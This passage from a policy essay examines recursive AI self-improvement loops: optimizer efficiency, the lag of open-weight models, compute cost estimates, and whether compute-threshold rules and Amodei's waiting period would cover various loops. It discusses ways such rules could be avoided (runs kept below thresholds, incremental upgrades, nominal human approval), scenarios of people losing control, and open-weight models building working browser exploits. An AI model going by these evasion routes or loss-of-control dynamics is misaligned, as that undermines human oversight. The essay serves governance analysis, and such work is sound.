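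Studies disagree about how much of the gain remains at that size. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that Muon and similar optimizers were up to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW on small models, but only 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion parameters. In the terms of ronbodkin's model, about a quarter of the small-scale gain transferred. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) suggests that poor settings explain much of the decline. Step size and similar settings have to change as the model grows, and when they were adjusted correctly, the advantage held steady across the sizes tested. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needed 10 to 15% fewer training tokens.

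Several developers have used Muon in expensive training runs, which suggests that it helps at scale but not by how much. Its adoption also shows that people working on a very small model can find a method that is useful for training the largest ones, though they still needed companies with large clusters to confirm it. Unlike the transformer's advantage, Muon's is at least as large on small models, so it lowers the compute requirement for those with the least compute.

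Humans invented Muon, and agents have not clearly matched it. Prime Intellect, a company that ran agents on the same contest, found them very good at searching through optimizers, tuning settings and combining known methods. The agents struggled to come up with new ideas and needed fresh human records to keep improving.

### How far open-weight models trail

A small group doesn't need efficient training methods if it can download the finished model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

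Other measures give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag is about twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, as on public ones. This may be because developers of open-weight models tune them more closely to public tests. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's estimate of that lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a similar range for slightly older models.

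| What is compared | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model (Amazon's Ergo), December 2026 | 6 months | Raschka |
| Average since January 2026, as of May | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
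| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4–7 months (6–10 through most of 2025) | AISI |

The cybersecurity figures matter most for bounded loops, because a fixed level of hacking ability can do harm. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judge that GLM-5.3 has the kind of strong abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but an independent test supports their judgment. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox's users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

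All these comparisons probably understate the distance to the leading companies, because they measure from when a closed model appears in public or in published tests. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, an open-weight model three months behind the release is five months behind the company. This hidden lead matters for who first runs a self-sustaining loop, but it only adds a few months to smaller actors' delay in running a bounded one.

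### A short lag is not a cheap one

The developers of these models are not small groups. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3.

A rough calculation gives a lower bound for its cost. Suppose K3 uses 70 billion parameters for each token, in the middle of the range given earlier, and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as the older Kimi K2 did. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, the run would have taken

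6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.55 × 10¹³ ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At 30% of peak speed and $1.50 to $3.00 per card-hour, that comes to between $9 million and $18 million. The true figure is probably higher, since newer models tend to train on more text and this estimate leaves out later stages of training. The estimate also leaves out experiments. If the final run made up 12 to 23% of the compute budget, as it did at Z.ai and MiniMax, the whole programme would cost between about $40 million and $150 million.

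A developer can stay within months of the public frontier while spending far less than OpenAI or Anthropic, but not on a university's budget. Chinese developers have less hardware than American ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. A tenth of the world's supply is still far more than Harvard's cluster provides.

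Even running the best open-weight model takes more than one GPU. Its three trillion parameters take up 1.5 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits each, which would fill the memory of 19 H100s. Renting those GPUs would cost about $30 to $60 an hour. A hobbyist can instead buy tokens from a provider, or use a smaller model that is further behind the frontier. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer GPU matched frontier models released a year earlier, or sometimes more recently.

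The lag also depends on someone continuing to fund open models and release them for free. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, treats their long-term future as depending more on economics than on ability.

### When 10²⁶ FLOP becomes 10²⁴

If nobody gives away a suitable model, a group has to wait until it can train one. If a fixed capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold each year, it will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3). Renting enough H100s for 10²⁴ FLOP would cost between $1.4 million and $2.8 million at today's prices. Harvard's cluster could do the work in about five weeks, whereas the original 10²⁶ FLOP would take it more than nine years.

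The wait changes a great deal with the rate:

| Basis for the rate | Fall per year | Years to 10²⁵ FLOP | Years to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.3 times | 8.5 | 17 |
| NanoGPT, January 2025 to March 2026 | 1.9 times | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, progress at the scale of notable models | 2.1 times | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Assumed central rate | 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
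| Amodei's figure for an individual laboratory | 4 times | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| NanoGPT, May 2024 to March 2026 | 6.6 times | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The slowest rate is too pessimistic for anyone who could afford 10²⁴ FLOP, because it describes runs a hundred million times smaller. The fastest rate is too optimistic. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 3 by January 2025, partly by adding methods that other researchers had already published. METR believes the records since then contain mostly original work, and in that period the time fell only about 1.9-fold a year. The contest also measures time on a fixed set of chips, so some of the gains come from using those chips better.

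It therefore seems reasonable to assume that the compute requirement falls by a factor of two to four each year, which puts the wait between about three and seven years. Cheaper hardware could shorten it. If the same money buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, the central estimate falls from 4.2 years to 3.2. A gain outside pretraining could also shorten the wait. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that teaching models to reason at length was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although such models cost more to run. Another gain of that size would halve the wait, because it would halve the remaining gap on a logarithmic scale.

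Secrecy would lengthen the wait, because leading laboratories don't publish everything they find.

### When groups share what they find

Sharing could do more than spread the leaders' methods. In the model by Burtsev, two laboratories can keep each other's gains growing, and the same mathematics applies to many small groups. Suppose there are *n* identical groups. Each unit of improvement at one group leads to *k* units in its own next round and *q* units at each of the others. The community's gains grow from round to round when

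*k* + (*n* − 1) × *q* > 1

If *k* is 0.3, a group working alone soon runs out of gains. If *q* is only 0.01, 72 such groups together are enough to pass the threshold.

The assumption that *q* stays the same as the community grows is weak, because groups that use the same model will often find the same things, and nobody can read and adopt the work of thousands of others. If each group can absorb at most 0.5 units from everyone else combined, the total is at most 0.8 and the gains fade, however many groups join. Separate improvements also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined changes they had tested one at a time, they found a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the individual gains.

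Burtsev also simulates an open community of three research groups, each too weak to sustain itself. The community has 20% less research effort than three more secretive laboratories, but it goes from human-level general AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for the laboratories. Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data.

Muon is an example of such an exchange. Contestants found the method on a tiny model, Moonshot and Z.ai used it to train very large ones, and anyone can now download those models and use them to search for the next method. But this exchange depends on companies with large clusters. Without them, small groups could not confirm a discovery at scale and would have no stronger model to start from. Burtsev's result is therefore more plausible for a community that includes developers like Moonshot than for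 hobbyists alone.

Such a community might also improve slowly. In the model, each development cycle multiplies gains by at most the community's total. If that total is 1.2 and a cycle takes a year, gains grow by at most 20% a year.

### How much time a frontier-only rule buys

If the self-improvement loop is bounded, a rule that covers only frontier developers may delay small groups by only months. If the leading companies' models have already passed a hazardous level of hacking ability, and developers outside the rule keep releasing weights, small groups can expect to get the weights of a similarly capable model about half a year after the public gets access to one, and how much compute they have hardly affects that date.

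A rule that stops the leading developers before they reach the hazardous level would delay other developers for longer, to the extent that those developers depend on the leaders' models and methods. Nobody has measured the extra delay, because the leaders have never stopped.

If a self-sustaining loop needs a fixed 10²⁶ FLOP, the rule implies that a group with 10²⁴ FLOP could run it in roughly three to seven years. A company with 10²⁵ FLOP would wait half as long. The wait could be much longer if the loop depends on discoveries that work only in the largest runs, or if it needs many experiments close to that size.

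If a self-improvement loop instead needs as much compute as the leaders have at the time, small groups can't catch up while the leaders' compute keeps growing. But a rule that capped the leaders' compute would also stop the requirement from rising, and small groups could begin to catch up.

A compute threshold meant to mark a fixed capability has to fall as algorithms improve. If the compute needed to reach that capability falls threefold each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to drop to about 3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 10²⁵ after just over two.

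## Which loops frontier-only rules would catch

Most existing AI rules apply based on how much compute was used to train a single model. Their requirements vary widely, and a rule can cover a self-improvement loop without slowing it.

### What triggers each rule

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (text from AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53*, 2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute on a model. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of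 catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law doesn't limit how fast developers may improve their models.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. The amended text from the New York State Senate covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts New York's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic AI research, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1426* gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. An earlier Senate text also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the amended act drops that provision. According to Morrison Foerster's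 *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

The EU's AI Act applies to smaller models. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP, and regulators presume that it poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. A model can also be classed as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models or if the European Commission designates it, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

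Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider under the Act only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below that level. This threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that anything the developer does to the model, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle.

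Anthropic has proposed rules that go beyond reporting. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, would let the government block dangerous deployments of models above 10²⁵ FLOP if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. In November, Amodei added a waiting period aimed at self-improvement. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the proposal, under which a developer could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". An agency could lengthen the wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says the framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety and security work.

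Two other proposals go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, and restrict research into more capable AI algorithms.

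### Five loops under these rules

| Loop | SB 53 and RAISE | EU AI Act | Amodei's waiting period | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | MIRI's draft treaty | Does the evidence favour covering it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a scaffold around a downloaded model | No | No | No | Depends on the system's traits | Only through the research limits | Weakly, except for hacking |
| Retraining an open-weight model on a small cluster | No | Not below a third of the original compute | No | Depends on the system's traits | Yes, above 16 H100-equivalents | Somewhat, for hazardous skills |
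| A university's discovery system | No | No | No | Depends on the system's traits | Yes, if it seeks better AI algorithms | Hardly |
| A developer just below 10²⁶ FLOP | No | Yes | Only if it counts as near the frontier | Probably | Yes | Strongly |
| A frontier company's internal research | Yes, but only reporting | Mostly, through the model's lifecycle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most strongly |

Compute thresholds never apply to a person who improves the scaffold around a downloaded model, because that person does no training. So far there is little reason to want them to apply, since self-modifying coding agents in published experiments barely outperformed scaffolds that anyone can download. Hacking is an exception because success is easy to check, but most of the ability is still in the model's weights, so a rule would do more good if it applied when a developer releases them.

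Retraining on a small cluster uses far less compute than the EU's one-third limit. For a model trained with 10²³ FLOP, the limit would be 3.3 × 10²². Fine-tuning Frontis-MA1 took about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If its reinforcement learning kept 64 H100s busy for 34 hours, that added about 2 × 10²¹, a fourteenth of the limit. The American state laws would probably not cover a group doing this, even if the model it downloaded had taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, because they define a frontier developer by the compute the developer itself used. There is more reason to cover retraining than scaffold changes because retraining can turn a rare success into a reliable skill, but nobody has yet shown that its gains continue from one generation to the next.

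The university's loop is the easiest to leave unregulated. A search like TTT-Discover's takes very little compute, and most of these searches have been on mathematical problems. If one found a better way to train language models, the developers that spend the most on compute would benefit most, so a rule on those developers would cover much of the danger. MIRI's treaty would stop the university from searching for such a method, which makes sense only if the method would leak to developers that no rule can restrain.

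The most serious gap in the state laws is that they could miss a developer that stays just below the threshold but is capable of serious self-improvement. A training run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly $125 million to $250 million on rented H100s. If final runs made up 12 to 23% of the developer's research compute, as they did at Z.ai and MiniMax, the whole programme would cost between about $550 million and $2.1 billion, which is more than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in 2023. The developer could also run a thousand experiments of 10²³ FLOP each without triggering either state law, because the threshold applies to each model separately. Tadepalli's exponents imply that a developer with Anthropic's labour and a tenth of its experiment compute would progress at about a third of Anthropic's pace.

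The evidence for a feedback loop is strongest inside the frontier companies. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. SB 53 covers this work but only produces information about it, while the waiting period would change the loop.

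Suppose a company trains a better model every 120 days. With a 14-day wait, it would do its research with the previous model for 12% of the cycle, and with a 90-day wait, for 75%. If AI shortened the cycle to a month, the 90-day rule would still keep at least 90 days between finishing a model and using it to build its successors. A waiting period that everyone obeyed would rule out growth that becomes infinite by a fixed date, because rounds of improvement could not keep getting shorter. It would not limit how much models improve in each round. A company might also avoid the wait by making a series of small upgrades, none "significantly" more capable than the last, unless the agency added up the changes.

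### What a threshold could measure

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit think tank, began a project on governing self-improvement in August 2026. *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports an $875,000 grant and a partnership with the Future of Life Institute. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in December, Krystal Jackson, IST's director for AI security research, asks how to tell recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Asking about configurations is more useful than asking how large a model is, because the same model can be a coding assistant in one configuration and run an unattended research loop in another. IST's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* acknowledges that there is "no consensus" on what oversight should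 look like.

Training compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before starting and an outsider can roughly check it against the hardware. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider both qualities in its annual review of the law's definitions, starting by January 2027. But the law also requires the department to keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That requirement favours raising the threshold as frontier runs grow, whereas a threshold that marks a fixed hazardous capability needs to fall.

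Experiment compute would be a better measure of a company's capacity for self-improvement if Tadepalli is right about how much it contributes. It would count the thousand smaller runs that a limit on each model misses. Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending is the closest proposal here, though it applies only to models already above 10²⁵ FLOP. Experiment compute is hard to measure because companies can move chips between experiments, training and customers. Outside estimates of how OpenAI divides its compute disagree widely. Regulators would need access to company records, and the measure would still miss the small loops.

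Capability is the measure most closely tied to the harm a bounded loop might do. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a reply to an EU consultation filed in the German parliament's lobbying register, calls capability tests the best metric but accepts training compute for now because it could provide legal certainty. A capability threshold could cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking. But a developer couldn't know before training whether the rule would apply, and the answer would depend on the scaffold. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, changes to the scaffold tripled one model's SWE-bench score. A regulator would therefore have to test with the best available scaffolds and leave a margin for better ones.

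Tests of self-improvement ability also need to be more open. OpenAI's "RSI Index" rose from 41.7% for GPT-5.5 to 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a survey on the Chinese site Huxiu, points out that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or the formula that combines them. A law could not rely on this score because only OpenAI can calculate it.

A rule could also depend on how much of the loop runs without people. Another article on Huxiu, 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), faults OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals for relying on capability and catastrophic risk instead of separating the steps of the loop. It suggests five levels:

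1. Ordinary AI assistance with research needs no extra limits.
2. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal needs isolation and logs.
3. A system that proposes its own hypotheses and changes its own structure needs limited resources and permissions, and outside tests.
4. A system that does most of the research process needs a licence and continuous auditing.
5. Nobody may develop full recursive self-improvement without supervision.

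These levels describe the mechanism well but are a poor measure of danger. ELITE rewrote its own code for $8 and would probably reach the third level, which requires outside tests. Anthropic's internal research is far more likely to produce a dangerous model, but it might get the same level or a lower one because people still choose most of its directions. Human approval is also hard to define, and *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. If someone approved every change without reading it, the loop would still formally count as open.

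The degree of closure therefore makes more sense as a second condition, applied only after a system passes some level of capability or a developer passes some level of experiment compute. Using both conditions would cover unattended research at a developer just below 10²⁶ FLOP while exempting most scaffold experiments.

### The cost of reaching small loops

Outside tests could cost far more than the loops they check. Having one agent attempt the WebArena-Pro benchmark costs $166 to about $800, roughly 20 to 100 times the price of the ELITE run. A company could afford that, but a student could not easily pay it for every experiment. Nearly all published loops are bounded. Regulating how people use AI instead of how developers build it would not avoid the problem. The Carnegie Endowment argues that use-based rules can be just as onerous, and often more so, because compliance costs discourage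 people from adopting models at all.

Enforcement would also be weak for the loops that need the least compute. A provider can interrupt a loop that runs on its closed model, but not one that runs on downloaded weights. From outside, an agent rewriting its own scaffold looks much like one doing ordinary programming. Even MIRI's limit on clusters, 16 H100-equivalents, would allow some of these loops. The best open-weight model would fit on 11 H200s, which are about as fast as H100s, and smaller models need far less hardware.

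Larger developers are easier to find, though governments have not yet built much of what they would need to supervise them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals, says that most of what the proposed system needs does not exist yet, including threshold definitions and institutions to carry out assessments. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) of the Future of Life Institute wants governments to limit companies' use of recursive self-improvement immediately. He also wants them to invest in technology that verifies how people use hardware, so that China and the United States could later check compliance with a deal. Such technology would work best on large clusters. Extending it to every rented graphics card would mean monitoring a lot of ordinary computing to find a few loops.

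### Why some people want a partial rule anyway

California's legislators knew that SB 53 was a partial measure. Their findings include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also warn that these companies' models may later pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. On this view, frontier rules can be justified even if danielms is wrong that they are enough, as long as they reduce the largest risk now and don't prevent governments from covering others later.

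The second condition matters in the United States, where Congress could override state laws. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. Both want to keep ordinary liability for harm alongside regulation. Liability could cover developers below a compute threshold, but it usually applies after the harm, and a small group may be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

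Amodei defends even the 14-day wait as a start. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports his view that a limited delay is enough to stop a new model from immediately working on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay. He opposes a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also argues that companies copy responsible practices that help a rival recruit staff, so a voluntary rule could spread.

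Häggström thinks the wait is far too short and wants Anthropic to stop unconditionally. If six more generations of models remained before people lost control, and no progress happened during each wait, waiting 14 days per generation would delay that loss of control by 84 days. Amodei's proposed legal minimum would delay it by 360 to 540 days. The real delay would be smaller, because companies would keep working with their older models during each wait. A year would still be useful if governments used it to build the missing institutions, but 14 days at one company is mainly a test of whether the rule can work.

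Partial rules would be easier to extend if governments knew when small loops were becoming dangerous. They won't learn much from SB 53, because it requires incident reports only for frontier models and merely encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving other models. Governments could instead test each leading open-weight model when it comes out. They could use METR's NanoGPT experiment to measure the model's ability to do AI research, and separate tests with the best available scaffolds to measure its ability to hack.
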